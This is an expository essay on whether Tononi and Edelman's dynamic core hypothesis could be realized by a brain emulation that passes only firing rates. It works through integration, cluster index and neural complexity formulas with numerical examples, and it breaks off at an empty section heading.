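# The Timescale of the Dynamic Core and Whether Firing Rates Alone Could Realize It

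## The dynamic core, firing rates and spike timing

The dynamic core hypothesis, proposed in *Consciousness and complexity* (Tononi and Edelman, 1998), holds that conscious experience depends on a shifting cluster of neuronal groups, mostly in the cerebral cortex and the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain. These groups exchange signals in both directions and, within hundreds of milliseconds, come to work as a single process, the dynamic core.

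A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain part by part, closely enough to behave as that brain would. It could reproduce every spike that neurons send one another, including when each one arrives, or it could pass along only firing rates, which are how often the neurons fire. It is hard to tell from the phrase "hundreds of milliseconds" whether an emulation that uses only rates could have a dynamic core, because a process may take that long and still depend on spikes that coincide within a few milliseconds.

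### Spikes, neuronal groups and reentry

A spike, or action potential, is an electrical pulse lasting about a millisecond. It travels along a neuron's axon, the output fibre, to the synapses, where it excites or inhibits other neurons. A cell's spikes are nearly identical in size and shape, but they vary in number and timing. The dispute over rates and timing is about whether the exact timing of a given number of spikes matters.

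Neurons in the cortex connect densely to their neighbours. *Reentry* (Edelman and Gally, 2013) describes how this local wiring produces neuronal groups, which are populations of strongly connected cells. The dynamic core hypothesis treats each group as one unit. The concept of neuronal groups comes from neural Darwinism, Edelman's wider theory of the brain. *Biology of consciousness* (Edelman, Gally and Baars, 2011) lists three tenets of that theory: development produces a large repertoire of varied circuits, experience selects among them by changing the strength of synapses, and reentry coordinates the resulting groups.

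Reentry is the ongoing two-way exchange of signals along reciprocal connections between brain areas. Edelman first proposed it as a general mechanism in the late 1970s. It resembles feedback, but Edelman and Gally distinguish the two. Feedback in an engineered control system carries the difference between the desired and actual output back along a fixed path so that the system can correct itself. Reentrant signals travel over many reciprocal paths at once, have no fixed error-correcting function, and acquire their significance through experience.

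Edelman and Gally also define reentry more narrowly, as two local populations of excitatory neurons stimulating each other at the same time. The populations must be reciprocally connected, but a single neuron doesn't need a return connection from the particular cells it drives. The fibres carry spikes, and the activity of the sending tissue determines both their timing and their rate. A reentrant signal in a real brain therefore has both a timing and a rate, and the definition doesn't specify which of them the receiving population needs.

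### The hypothesis of 1998

According to the obituary *Darwin's neuroscientist*, Edelman tried to establish formal mappings between the properties of experience and the properties of neural processes. He wanted more than a list of brain areas or kinds of activity that accompany consciousness. His 1998 argument with Tononi therefore starts from introspection, according to *Consciousness and complexity* (Sarasso, Casali and colleagues, 2021), a review that borrows the 1998 paper's title. Each experience is unified, so a person looking at a street sees one scene, with its colours, shapes and movements together. Each experience is also one of a huge number that the person could have had instead. Tononi's summary in the Swartz Foundation's *Toward Animal Models of Attention and Consciousness* adds that we can reach any of these states in a fraction of a second. Tononi and Edelman concluded that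 the neural process behind experience must also be both integrated and differentiated.

A brain process does not logically have to share the properties of the experience it supports, so most of the support for the hypothesis has to come from testing its predictions.

Lundervold (2010), in *On consciousness, resting state fMRI, and neurodynamics*, restates the hypothesis almost in its original words. It comes to this:

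- A group of neurons contributes directly to experience only when it belongs to a distributed functional cluster, and that cluster must reach high integration in hundreds of milliseconds.
- The cluster must also be highly differentiated, which means that it has a large repertoire of different activity patterns. High values of a measure called complexity indicate this.
- A large cluster of neuronal groups exists that meets both conditions over hundreds of milliseconds. This is the dynamic core.

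A functional cluster is a set of units that interact much more strongly with one another than with the rest of the system. Tononi and Edelman had numerical measures of integration and complexity, both based on information theory, which is the mathematics of uncertainty and statistical dependence.

Neither property alone indicates consciousness. During a generalized seizure, or in deep sleep without dreams, large parts of the cortex are active in synchrony, so activity in one place depends heavily on activity in another. But the patterns are stereotyped, and the person is unconscious. Sarasso and colleagues conclude that the spatial extent of synchronous activity cannot serve as a measure of consciousness. Tagliazucchi, Behrens and Laufs (2013), in *Sleep Neuroimaging and Models of Consciousness*, illustrate the opposite case with the photodiode, a light sensor that is either on or off. A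 thousand photodiodes side by side have a repertoire of 2<sup>1000</sup> joint states, but a change in one does not affect any other, so they are a thousand small systems rather than one large one.

The core is "dynamic" in that its membership can change from one moment to the next, rather than being a fixed list of brain areas. A neuronal group may belong to it now and drop out shortly afterwards, and the core can cut across the usual anatomical boundaries. In the restatements, the figure of hundreds of milliseconds, or "less than a second", refers to the time in which the cluster reaches high integration, the time scale on which the core counts as one process, and the time within which it settles on one pattern out of its repertoire. Tagliazucchi and colleagues also apply the figure to changes in membership. All of these durations describe large-scale events rather than single spikes.

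The hypothesis predicts that parts of the thalamus and cortex contribute directly to consciousness, but that the cerebellum, despite its many neurons, does not, because its wiring does not favour high complexity. Clinical cases are fairly consistent with this. Edelman and colleagues list patients who stayed conscious after losing the cerebellum, the hippocampus, the frontal cortex or an entire hemisphere, whereas destroying the intralaminar nuclei, small regions of the thalamus that project widely to the cortex, can permanently end consciousness.

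Complexity should also fall in dreamless sleep, anaesthesia and seizures, and stay high in dreaming. Sarasso and colleagues collected 182 human studies that used measures of this broad kind, and every study that compared the presence of consciousness with its absence found them reliable. This is good evidence for pairing integration with differentiation. But we can infer little about spikes from these studies, because they used brain scans and electrical or magnetic recordings that register many neurons at once.

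### Three senses of firing rate

"Firing rate" can mean at least three things, and the case for or against a rate-based core depends on which is meant. A windowed rate is the number of spikes in a stated time window divided by the window's length. An instantaneous rate is a neuron's expected number of spikes per second at a given moment. A population rate is the average number of spikes per second per neuron in a group.

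In a group of 1,000 neurons that each fire about five times a second, five fire in a typical millisecond. Suppose a light flashes and, in one millisecond shortly afterwards, 50 neurons fire before the group returns to its old level. The population rate in that millisecond is 50 spikes divided by 1,000 neurons and by 0.001 seconds, or 50 spikes per second. The rate has risen tenfold in a millisecond, although no neuron needed to fire twice. Averaged over a 200-millisecond window around the flash, it rises only from 5 to about 5.2 spikes per second.

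Estimating the instantaneous rate requires repeated trials, because in any single millisecond a neuron either fires or does not. If a neuron fires in the critical millisecond in 20 of 400 repetitions of the flash, its chance of firing in that millisecond is 5 per cent, which corresponds to 50 spikes per second. This rate, too, can rise and fall within milliseconds. A network that works with rates is therefore slow only if its rates are averages over long windows or its units respond slowly.

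Even the instantaneous firing rates of two neurons don't determine how often they fire together. Suppose each neuron fires in a given millisecond on 20 of 400 occasions. If they are independent, both should fire in that millisecond on about one occasion (400 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1). If both fire on ten occasions, with their individual rates unchanged, they show spike synchrony, meaning that their spikes coincide more often than their rates predict. Part of the question about the dynamic core is whether these extra coincidences have any effect that the rates alone could not produce.

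Tagliazucchi and colleagues point out that neurons can maintain or even raise their firing rates in sleep, so a mere drop in firing cannot explain why consciousness fades. This rules out the overall level of firing as the mark of consciousness, but not patterns of firing rates, because two brains with the same average level can differ completely in how the rates of their groups of neurons vary together from moment to moment.

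### Integration time and timing precision

Integration time is how long neuronal groups need to interact before they form a functional cluster. Under the dynamic core hypothesis, it is hundreds of milliseconds. Edelman and colleagues later cited evidence that signals may spread through the core in intervals that recur roughly every 100 milliseconds.

Timing precision is the smallest shift in spike times that changes what the system does. In a simulation, one can estimate it by jittering the spikes, or shifting them by small random times without changing their number. If shifts of up to two milliseconds make no difference and shifts of up to ten do, the precision is between two and ten milliseconds.

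Integration time and timing precision are both measured in milliseconds, but they are different quantities. A rowing crew and a group of people pushing a stalled car may each need half a minute to get up to speed, but the rowers' blades must enter the water almost together throughout, while the people pushing the car can coordinate much less closely. The half minute corresponds to integration time, and how closely they must coordinate corresponds to timing precision. The 1998 principles give a figure for integration time but none for timing precision.

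### Two kinds of emulation

The units of a spiking brain emulation send each other individually timed spikes, while those of a rate-coded emulation send firing rates. Lundervold's work on brain imaging describes small models that show this difference, though none of them emulates a person's brain.

The spiking model simulates a single neuron with a simplified form of the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe how a cell's voltage changes as charged atoms cross its membrane. Lundervold drove the neuron with a weak current that oscillated 200 times a second and added random noise. With the right amount of noise, the neuron fired at intervals of about five milliseconds or whole multiples of that. The output of such a model includes the times of the spikes.

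The rate model is of the type that Hugh Wilson and Jack Cowan introduced in the 1970s. Each unit stands for a region or a mass of neurons, and its state is one number, its activity. In a simplified version for the resting brain the rule is

u(t + Δt) = A u(t) + ξ(t), with A = (1 − αΔt)**1** + WΔt.

Here u(t) is the list of all the activities at time t, and Δt is the time step. The constant α sets how quickly an activity dies away by itself, **1** is the identity matrix, W holds the strengths of the connections between units, and ξ is noise. At each step every unit loses a little of its activity, and gains or loses some according to the activity of the units connected to it. If W contains connections in both directions, the units influence one another. The rule contains no spikes, but it can still describe fast events. Lundervold reports a simulation by Gustavo Deco and colleagues, with a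 model of this family, whose units oscillated about 40 times a second, or once every 25 milliseconds.

The term "rate-coded" covers a range of designs. A unit may represent one neuron or a group of thousands, and the network may update its rates every millisecond or every tenth of a second. An objection to the coarsest designs may therefore not apply to the finest.

### What hangs on the answer

Tononi and Edelman did not limit consciousness to living tissue. Tononi's summary for the Swartz Foundation attributes it to interactions among groups of neurons rather than to brain cells as such, and Edelman and colleagues judged in 2011 that there was enough evidence to consider building a conscious artifact. But the theory requires a dynamic core, so an emulation without one would not be conscious, however well it talked or remembered. Moral claims that depend on its consciousness would then fail,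 such as the claim that deleting it would be wrong because of the experiences it would lose. Claims with another basis, such as a promise to the person whose brain was the model, would not be affected.

Whether a rate-coded emulation could have a core comes down to three questions.

Integration and complexity are functions of the joint activity of a system's units, and whether they can validly be computed from firing rates is a mathematical question. A positive answer would apply equally to rates from a living brain, which runs on spikes, so it would not show that a network without spikes can do what the brain does.

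Even if the formulas accept firing rates, a rate network might not produce the same values as a spiking one. Its units might all rise and fall together, as in a seizure, or become independent of one another, in conditions where the spiking brain does neither. Testing this requires running rate networks or disturbing the timing in spiking ones.

Matching a waking brain on every measure may not be sufficient for a rate network to have a core. The two principles of 1998 give necessary conditions for consciousness, without claiming that they are sufficient. Edelman and colleagues later wrote that no measure of integration alone can account for the mechanisms behind experience. A sceptic could therefore accept all the measurements and still deny that the network has a core, arguing that its units do not interact in the way the theory requires.

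## What the theory's authors wrote about time and synchrony

Tononi and Edelman gave an integration time in 1998 but no timing precision. Any view they had about precision would have to be found in their later writing, when they mostly worked apart. Tononi developed the pairing of integration and differentiation into integrated information theory, which ties the amount of consciousness to Φ, a measure of how much information a system integrates. Edelman stayed closer to the biology and kept writing about reentry between the cortex and the thalamus.

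Tononi wrote most of the passages that describe brain activity as firing rates, and Edelman wrote most of those that make synchrony important. Tononi's passages strictly belong to a successor of the dynamic core hypothesis, but Tononi (2004), in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, treats the two as continuous. He writes that the set of elements underlying consciousness changes over time and can be considered a "dynamic core".

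### Passages that describe activity as firing rates

The clearest passage in favour of rates dates from 2003, when Tononi and Olaf Sporns published a method for calculating how much information a system integrates. The method applies to a set of elements whose activities fluctuate randomly and influence one another. Tononi and Sporns suggested that the elements could be groups of neurons, and the activities the "firing rates of such groups over hundreds of milliseconds". This is a population rate averaged over a long window, so it leaves out the timing of spikes within that window. If one group fires eight sharp volleys in 200 milliseconds and another group of the same size fires the same number of spikes evenly, both get the same value.

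They offered this as one way to think of the variables, and the mathematics doesn't depend on it. The passage is good evidence that Tononi thought slow rates were acceptable in a model, but weaker evidence that he thought nothing faster mattered in the brain.

A year later Tononi made a similar assumption. He asks the reader to imagine a system of neuron groups, each sharing inputs and outputs, such as cortical minicolumns (narrow vertical columns of cells). Each group can be in one of several states, "different firing levels, each of which lasts for a few hundred milliseconds". This too is a simplification, as he says when he introduces it.

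His wording is looser on what specifies a particular experience. If the elements are local groups of neurons, he writes, the relevant variables are "their firing patterns over tens to hundreds of milliseconds". A firing pattern could be a set of activity levels, one for each group, or it could be the arrangement of spikes within the interval, in which case timing would be part of the experience. His diagrams suggest levels, since they give each element a single activity value between 0 and 1 at each moment.

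Firing rates also appear in his account of how the core changes its membership. He suggests that attention changes both the firing rates of neurons, which makes some contents of experience more salient, and their readiness to fire, which moves the boundary of the core. He illustrates the shifting boundary with a small model in which three sets of elements stand for visual areas, auditory areas and areas that serve no single sense. When he mimicked a deep deactivation of the auditory set, that set dropped out of the main integrated cluster, while Φ fell only from 61 to 57 bits. In this account, groups of neurons join or leave the core because they become more or less responsive, and he doesn't mention the timing of their spikes.

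### How long the core takes and how finely it is timed

Tononi also explains why consciousness takes time. A sensory experience needs up to 100 or 200 milliseconds to form fully. When experimenters stimulate the touch areas of the cortex directly with weak currents, they may have to continue for 500 milliseconds before the person feels anything. In monkeys, many neurons in the visual cortex respond to a figure whether or not the animal reports seeing it, and their firing predicts the report only after 80 to 100 milliseconds.

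His explanation is that the parts of the core need time to affect one another. If one half of the brain were forced into many different firing patterns, the other half would show no different effects a tenth of a millisecond later, so Φ would be zero. After 100 milliseconds, the effects would have had time to appear. Waiting much longer would add nothing, because the system settles into states that depend less and less on the original stimulation. He therefore expects Φ to peak between tens and hundreds of milliseconds. This is compatible with a computer model of nine visual areas, in which neurons in several areas took at least 80 milliseconds to produce a specific, correlated firing pattern that then lasted for several hundred milliseconds.

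Tononi's argument is about how long effects take to spread. They can take hundreds of milliseconds whether or not each step depends on precise timing, so the core's timescale doesn't show that firing rates are enough.

Suppose that 40 groups of 100 neurons form a chain, and that a signal takes five milliseconds to pass from one group to the next, so it crosses the chain in about 200 milliseconds. Each neuron receives input from all 100 neurons in the previous group and fires only if at least 20 spikes reach it within two milliseconds. If the neurons in the first group all fire together, those in the second do too, and the signal reaches the end. If the same 100 spikes are spread evenly over 20 milliseconds, only ten arrive in any two milliseconds, so the second group doesn't fire and the signal goes no further. In both cases, each neuron in the first group fires once, and its rate over those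 20 milliseconds is 50 spikes per second. The chain has an integration time of about 200 milliseconds, but scattering the first group's spikes by much more than five milliseconds in either direction stops it from working.

The chain is a problem for rates averaged over long windows, but a rate unit that updated every millisecond could pass on the difference between synchronous and spread-out firing. Over a two-millisecond window, the first group's population rate is 500 spikes per second when its neurons fire together and 50 when their spikes are spread out.

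Real brains also carry out processes whose steps are much shorter than the whole. In *The Neural Correlates of Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch (2008) describe how people can decide whether a picture contains an animal. Activity sweeps from the retina through a series of visual areas in as little as 150 milliseconds, which leaves about ten milliseconds for each stage, enough for a neuron to fire only a few spikes. Tononi and Koch doubt that this sweep is conscious by itself, so it isn't an example of a dynamic core. But a model that averaged firing rates over the full 150 milliseconds would lose the order of the stages.

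Tononi's account of grain provides a better argument for slow rates. The value of Φ depends on what counts as a single state of the system, and he holds that the right grain, in both space and time, is the one that makes Φ largest. If Φ were largest when each state was a firing level lasting 100 milliseconds, two patterns with the same level but different spike times would be the same state and would not differ in experience.

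This argument depends on where the peak is, and Tononi says only that it is likely to fall between tens and hundreds of milliseconds. His reason is about how long effects take to spread, and we can't tell from that how long a single state should last. The range is also wide enough to be consistent with both sides of the dispute. Gamma rhythms, the fast brain rhythms most often associated with consciousness, repeat roughly 30 to 70 times a second, or once every 14 to 33 milliseconds. States lasting ten milliseconds could follow the slower of these rhythms, while states lasting 200 would average over at least six cycles. Even if the core's states were slow, the precise timing of spikes could still help determine which state came next.

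### Passages that give synchrony a role

Synchrony seems much more important in Edelman's later papers. Edelman and colleagues wrote in 2011 that reentrant coupling can produce "synchronous time-locked patterns of activity essential to connecting" the functions of different brain areas. They cite recordings in which separate cortical areas show stronger gamma synchrony when they contribute to the contents of consciousness, sometimes in step with the slower theta rhythm. They also cite evidence that synchrony binds features processed by different areas into a single scene.

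They are more tentative about the integration intervals that recur about ten times a second. They write that there is evidence "to suggest the possibility" of such intervals, and that the core may periodically switch from driving one population of neuronal groups to driving another. Such intervals imply that the core works in cycles, but we can't infer from them how closely spikes must coincide within a cycle.

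In 2013 Edelman and Gally wrote that reentry binds features from different senses "by synchronizing and integrating patterns of neural activity". They suggested that synchrony might arise if the incoming fibres mostly contact inhibitory neurons. Firing at one site would then briefly silence the other, and the alternation could produce networks of distant areas that oscillate together. They also mention a proposal that the fibres between the cortex and the thalamus adjust how fast they conduct signals, so that even widely separated areas can be active in synchrony. If this is right, the brain regulates when signals arrive, which suggests that arrival times matter.

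Tononi also gives synchrony a role when he discusses grain. He suggests that Φ may be higher if the elements are whole minicolumns rather than single neurons, because the synchronous firing of a minicolumn may have a significant effect on the rest of the brain, while the asynchronous firing of various combinations of neurons may have less. A fast population rate can represent this kind of synchrony, which is within a group rather than between groups. A firing level that lasts a few hundred milliseconds would not, so the passage fits poorly with his own simplified model.

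Elsewhere he mentions synchronization and gain modulation as examples of switching mechanisms that can change how one brain area affects another. Gain modulation is a change in how strongly a neuron responds to a given input, and a network of rate units can have it without any spikes. If the two mechanisms can do the same job, that job doesn't require synchrony, but he doesn't say whether they can.

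Tononi and Koch discuss the matter at greatest length. They begin with the case for synchrony, an idea Koch had put forward with Francis Crick in 1990. When someone sees a red square and a green cross, neurons for all four features are active, and their raised firing rates alone don't indicate which colour goes with which shape. If the red neurons fire in step with the square neurons, and the green with the cross, the ambiguity disappears. They write that using rates for this would be "more cumbersome and probably slower", which leaves open that rates could do it. Models also predict that, at the same level of firing, synchronous input has more effect on its targets than asynchronous input.

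Then they argue against treating synchrony as the ingredient that makes a perception conscious:

- Some experiences, such as pure darkness or pure blue, have no separate parts that need binding.
- An experience depends on which neurons are silent as well as which are active, and there is nothing to bind among the silent ones.
- A generalized seizure, with its extreme synchrony, should produce the most binding of all, yet it ends consciousness.

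Tononi and Koch's objections thus weaken the idea that synchrony labels features as belonging together more than the idea that it makes signals effective, since a brain that experiences pure blue still has to send signals between areas. The seizure case is evidence that too much synchrony is harmful, and Edelman and Gally report a similar argument about the anaesthetic propofol, which induces slow, highly synchronous oscillations. Neither case shows whether a brain could do without synchrony.

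Tononi and Koch conclude that there can be "synchrony without consciousness, though perhaps not consciousness without synchrony", at least in mammalian brains. They also think that synchrony inevitably accompanies neural activity in a brain as densely connected as ours. If so, we would never observe consciousness without synchrony, even if consciousness didn't depend on it.

### What "synchronous" refers to

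These authors use the word "synchronous" for several different things, some of which a rate network could have. Spike synchrony is a relation between individual neurons, while the gamma synchrony recorded from outside the skull is a relation between large populations whose summed activity rises and falls in step. Edelman and Gally use the word more broadly, to mean that levels of activity go up and down together. They observe that these levels fluctuate in a coordinated way in reentrantly connected networks, and in the next sentence they call the fluctuations "temporally varying patterns of synchronous activity". Synchrony in this sense is a relation between rates.

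Even fast synchrony between groups doesn't require spikes. The rate units in the simulation that Lundervold reports oscillated within the gamma range, and two rate units could in principle oscillate in step.

So the authors' references to synchrony also don't show that the theory requires spike synchrony. The authors may be describing how the brain happens to achieve integration. Similarly, accounts of human circulation mention the heartbeat because the heart pumps blood in pulses, but patients can live with almost no pulse if an implanted pump moves their blood in a steady stream. If the theory does require synchrony, it may be a kind that firing rates can have. Only a requirement for spike synchrony beyond what the rates predict would rule out every rate-coded emulation.

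### Three readings of the texts

There are three ways to read these passages. The core may consist of relations among the firing rates of neuronal groups, so that spike timing matters only through its effect on the rates. It may consist of those same relations, which the brain uses synchrony to produce. Or synchrony may be part of the core itself, so that a system without synchrony has no core.

The pure rate reading fits the 2003 suggestion about group firing rates, the long-lasting firing levels in the 2004 model, and Tononi's account of attention. But the two most explicit passages are modelling assumptions, and Tononi thinks synchronous firing within a minicolumn may have effects that asynchronous firing lacks. A supporter can accommodate that remark by letting the rates change within milliseconds, but then has to give up the slow rates that made the 2003 passage clear.

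In their 2011 paper, Edelman and colleagues write that the core consists of ongoing reciprocal signalling within the cortex and between the cortex and the thalamus. The word "essential" in the next sentence is the best evidence that synchrony is also part of the core. But they write only that reentrant coupling "can result in" synchronous patterns. Later, after describing recordings of people whose two eyes see different images, they presume that reentrant activity generates and maintains the synchrony. If synchrony were part of the core, one would expect them to write that the coupling must result in it. The word "can" isn't decisive, because they may only mean that some reentrant coupling never becomes strong enough to form a core.

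Treating synchrony as a means of integration fits more of the passages than either alternative. It accounts for the 2011 wording, in which reentry produces synchrony, which helps connect the areas, and for Tononi's pairing of synchronization with gain modulation. It also fits Tononi and Koch's criticism that other approaches propose "seemingly important neural ingredients", synchronization among them, without explaining why they matter or whether they are always necessary. In their view, a theory of integrated information should supply that explanation, so synchrony would matter because of what it does for integration. Synchrony could still be "essential" on this reading if it were the only means of integration that a brain has.

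At least one outside account treats synchrony as separate from the core. *Lateral Information Processing by Spiking Neurons*, a 2011 proposal for a model of consciousness, includes the objection that the dynamic core "cannot account for gamma synchrony EEG", which it calls the best marker of consciousness. The objection makes sense only if synchrony isn't already part of the hypothesis. But it is weak evidence of what Tononi and Edelman meant, because it comes in a brief comparison with a rival model built around zones of synchronized neurons, and because Edelman and colleagues cited gamma synchrony as support for their own view that same year.

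None of these passages settles whether firing rates alone could realize the dynamic core. They describe brains, where rates and spike timing occur together. To choose between the readings, the authors would have had to consider a system with the same relations among its rates but no spikes.

If the pure rate reading is right, a rate-coded emulation loses nothing the core requires, provided its rates change quickly enough. If synchrony is a means of producing certain relations, the emulation needs another way to produce them, and experiments would have to show whether it has one. If synchrony is part of the core, an emulation with fast rates could reproduce groups that oscillate in step, but not individual spikes that coincide.

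## Calculating integration and complexity from firing rates

Tononi and Edelman's writings leave open whether synchrony belongs to the dynamic core. They do describe the core as a functional cluster of high complexity, and there are formulas for both functional clustering and complexity. These formulas apply to any set of numbers describing what each unit is doing. Because they neither refer to spikes nor set a time within which spikes must coincide, they don't rule out a rate-coded emulation by definition. But the result depends heavily on which numbers one chooses.

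### Entropy, mutual information and integration

Entropy is a measure of how uncertain one is about the state of something before observing it. If a unit takes state x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x),

where the sum runs over all the possible states. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Varley (2024), in *Generalized decomposition of multivariate information*, uses the example of a fair die. Before anyone looks at it, its entropy is ln 6, or 1.79 nats. Someone who learns that the number is even still has three possibilities left, with an entropy of ln 3, or 1.10 nats, and has therefore gained 0.69 nats of information.

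Mutual information is how much observing one part of a system reduces uncertainty about another:

MI(A; B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A, B).

It is zero when A and B are independent. Integration extends the idea from two parts to any number of units:

I(X) = Σ H(x<sub>i</sub>) − H(X).

Here x<sub>i</sub> is the activity of unit i, and H(X) is the joint entropy of all the units. The more the units depend on one another, the further the joint entropy falls below the sum of their individual entropies. If we cut the system into two parts, A and B, its integration is the integration inside A, plus the integration inside B, plus the mutual information between A and B.

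### The cluster index and neural complexity

Tononi, McIntosh and colleagues (1998), in *Functional Clustering*, turned the notion of a functional cluster into a ratio. For a subset S of the system X, the cluster index is

CI(S) = I(S) / MI(S; X − S),

where X − S is everything outside the subset. An index near 1 means that the units in S depend on one another about as much as they depend on the rest of the system. An index far above 1 indicates a functional cluster, and the index is infinite if S is entirely independent of its surroundings.

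A functional cluster could still be as monotonous as a seizure, so the theory also needs a measure of complexity. Tononi, Sporns and Edelman introduced one in *A measure for brain complexity* (1994). It is high when small subsets of the system are relatively independent but large ones are not. For a system of n units,

C<sub>N</sub> = Σ ⟨MI(S<sub>k</sub>; X − S<sub>k</sub>)⟩, summed from k = 1 to n/2.

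S<sub>k</sub> is a subset of k units, and the angle brackets mean an average over all subsets of that size. The formula takes the mutual information between each subset and the rest of the system, averages it for each subset size, and adds up the averages.

### A worked example with four groups

Estimating entropies directly requires the probability of every joint state, and even a small system has too many of those to observe. There is a shortcut if the activities follow a joint Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to several variables. The entropy is then

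H(X) = ½ ln[(2πe)<sup>n</sup> |Ω|],

where Ω is the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of units varies together, and |Ω| is its determinant. Integration becomes simpler still:

I(X) = −½ ln |R|.

R is the correlation matrix, which is the covariance matrix after rescaling every unit to a variance of 1. Its determinant is 1 when all the correlations are zero and falls towards 0 as the units become predictable from one another.

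Suppose four neuronal groups each have a variance of 1. The correlation is 0.6 within the pairs {1,2} and {3,4}, and 0.1 between groups in different pairs. For groups 1 and 2, the determinant is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, so their integration is 0.22314 nats. For all four groups, the determinant is 0.4032 and the integration is 0.45416 nats. Subtracting the integration within each pair leaves the mutual information between the pairs, 0.45416 − 2 × 0.22314 = 0.0079 nats. The cluster index of {1,2} is 0.223 divided by 0.0079, or about 28.

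Other subsets have far lower cluster indices. The index of {1,3} is only 0.01, because each group depends mostly on a partner outside the subset. Adding group 3 to {1,2} lowers the index to 1.02. The calculation therefore recovers the boundary we built into the example.

To calculate the complexity, we first separate each group from the other three, which gives 0.2247 nats every time. There are three ways to split the four groups into two pairs. Keeping the correlated partners together gives 0.0079 nats, and each of the other two splits gives 0.4441, so the average is 0.2987. C<sub>N</sub> is the sum of the two averages, 0.523 nats.

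Published values of C<sub>N</sub> are comparable only if they follow the same convention. Barnett, Buckley and Bullock (2010), in *A Graph Theoretic Interpretation of Neural Complexity*, write the measure as

C<sub>N</sub> = Σ [(k/n) I(X) − ⟨I(S<sub>k</sub>)⟩], summed from k = 1 to n − 1.

This form compares the integration of each part with its proportional share of the whole. It gives half as much weight to splits into equal halves, so the result for the same four groups is 0.374. *A probabilistic study of neural complexity* (2009) also divides by the number of subset sizes, and its weights give 0.150.

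The Gaussian version has a more serious problem. Barnett and colleagues explain that C<sub>N</sub> should be low both for independent units and for units that all do the same thing. But *Functional complexity emerging from anatomical constraints in the brain* (2016) points out that the Gaussian version becomes infinite under complete synchrony, when there is no differentiation. If all the correlations among our four groups were 0.9, C<sub>N</sub> would be 2.15 nats, and if they were 0.99, it would be 4.46. A high value therefore isn't enough to distinguish a waking brain from a seizure. If a rate-coded emulation scored higher than the brain it copied, that might be because its units were more synchronized.

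### Searching for a cluster

In a real system nobody knows in advance where the boundaries of a cluster are, so many subsets have to be compared. Integration and mutual information grow differently with subset size, which makes a direct comparison unfair. Tononi and colleagues correct for this with simulated systems that have the same number of units and the same total integration as the data, but equal correlations between all pairs and therefore no clusters. They divide the integration and the mutual information of each real subset by the averages for simulated subsets of the same size. After this correction, the index for groups 1 and 2 in our example is about 61 instead of 28. The simulated systems also show how large an index can arise by chance.

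The method was tested on 1,000 samples from an artificial system of 11 units, six of which formed a cluster while the other five were independent. It identified those six, with an index of 47. In a second system, where every pair of units had the same average correlation of 0.32, the indices stayed close to 1.

An exhaustive search is possible only for one or two dozen units, because every additional unit doubles the number of splits. For larger systems, the search samples subsets at random and then improves on the best ones. Avena-Koenigsberger, Goñi and colleagues (2014), in *Using Pareto optimality to explore the topology and dynamics of the human connectome*, had the same problem with C<sub>N</sub> and used an approximation that holds when the correlations are small.

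Tononi and colleagues also applied the method to brain scans of eight people with chronic schizophrenia and eight healthy volunteers, who performed simple tasks such as judging whether a word named a living thing. The scans measured blood flow over about a minute. In the healthy volunteers, 11 locations chosen for the demonstration fell into two clusters, one in the left hemisphere and one containing the rest. The patients' scans showed no boundary between these two sets of locations.

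### The formulas contain no timescale

A minute is hundreds of times longer than the period in which a core is supposed to form. Tononi and colleagues recognised that the variation in their data came from differences between people and between tasks. Variation within one person during one task would reflect how brain regions exchange signals in real time, but measuring it requires much finer time resolution. The formula worked just as well on the slow data.

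*Brainstem stimulation augments information integration in the cerebral cortex of desflurane-anesthetized rats* applied the same definition of I(X) to much faster data, the spikes of individual neurons, recording a 1 for every millisecond in which a neuron fired and a 0 for every other millisecond. The time bins in the two studies differ by a factor of 60,000. The definitions of I(X), the cluster index and C<sub>N</sub> allow either bin length. The analyst chooses the units, the aspect of their activity to measure, and the length of the time window. *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data* presents a later measure whose definition explicitly includes a timescale for the user to set.

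Tononi and colleagues write that, given enough time, all parts of the brain are probably connected to some degree, but that over "a few hundred milliseconds" only certain regions interact quickly and strongly enough to form a cluster. Those few hundred milliseconds are again an integration time, and the analyst could describe the activity within them by one average rate or by hundreds of separate millisecond values.

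### How the window changes the answer

One common way to compare two neurons is to count the spikes of each in many windows of the same length and calculate the correlation between the counts. *A theoretical framework for analyzing coupled neuronal networks* uses this measure, dividing the covariance of the two counts by the square root of the product of their variances. Windowed rates are the counts divided by the constant window length, so they have the same correlations and integration as the counts.

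Consider two pairs of neurons in which every neuron fires at random, on average 20 times a second. The two neurons in Pair A fire at exactly the same moment twice a second on average, perhaps because a third neuron drives both, and otherwise fire independently. In a window of T seconds, each neuron's spike count has a variance of 20T, and the covariance of the two counts is 2T. T cancels when the covariance is divided by the variance, so the correlation is 0.1 whether the window lasts five milliseconds or a second.

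The neurons in Pair B share spikes only by chance, but their rates drift up and down together with a standard deviation of 5 spikes per second. The drift is slow enough that the rates stay roughly constant over 200 milliseconds, so the covariance is 25T² and each variance is 20T + 25T². In a five-millisecond window, the random variation in individual spikes is much larger than the shared drift, and the correlation is only 0.006. In a 200-millisecond window it is 0.2. Pair A looks more closely connected than Pair B in windows shorter than about 90 milliseconds, and less closely connected in longer ones.

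Long windows can also hide a connection almost completely. Suppose a third pair of neurons, Pair C, has the same two extra coincidences per second as Pair A, but whenever either neuron fires, the other fires at 19 instead of 20 spikes per second for the next 50 milliseconds. This small deficit lasts long enough to remove as many near-coincidences as there are extra exact ones, so the two effects almost cancel in a long window.

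| Correlation between spike counts | 5 ms window | 50 ms window | 200 ms window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A: shared spikes | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Pair B: shared slow drift | 0.006 | 0.059 | 0.200 |
| Pair C: shared spikes, then a deficit | 0.095 | 0.050 | 0.013 |

A cumulative correlation can detect a case like Pair C. It starts with spikes that coincide, then includes pairs of spikes further and further apart. *Locomotion modulates specific functional cell types in the mouse visual thalamus* uses a measure of this kind. For Pair C, the cumulative correlation would rise at once and then fall back to zero over 50 milliseconds.

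The choice of window also affects real measurements. *Neural Synchrony Gives Rise to Amplitude- and Duration-Invariant Encoding Consistent With Perception* measured synchrony between electrosensory nerve cells by comparing their spikes in five-millisecond bins over a longer window. The results were similar for windows of about 6 to 60 milliseconds, but values fell as the window lengthened towards 250 milliseconds.

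The neurons in pair A are linked only by spikes that occur at exactly the same time, but their average rates over 200 milliseconds are still correlated because each shared spike adds one to both counts. Some of the integration found in studies of slow rates may therefore be due to synchrony.

### What counting spikes throws away

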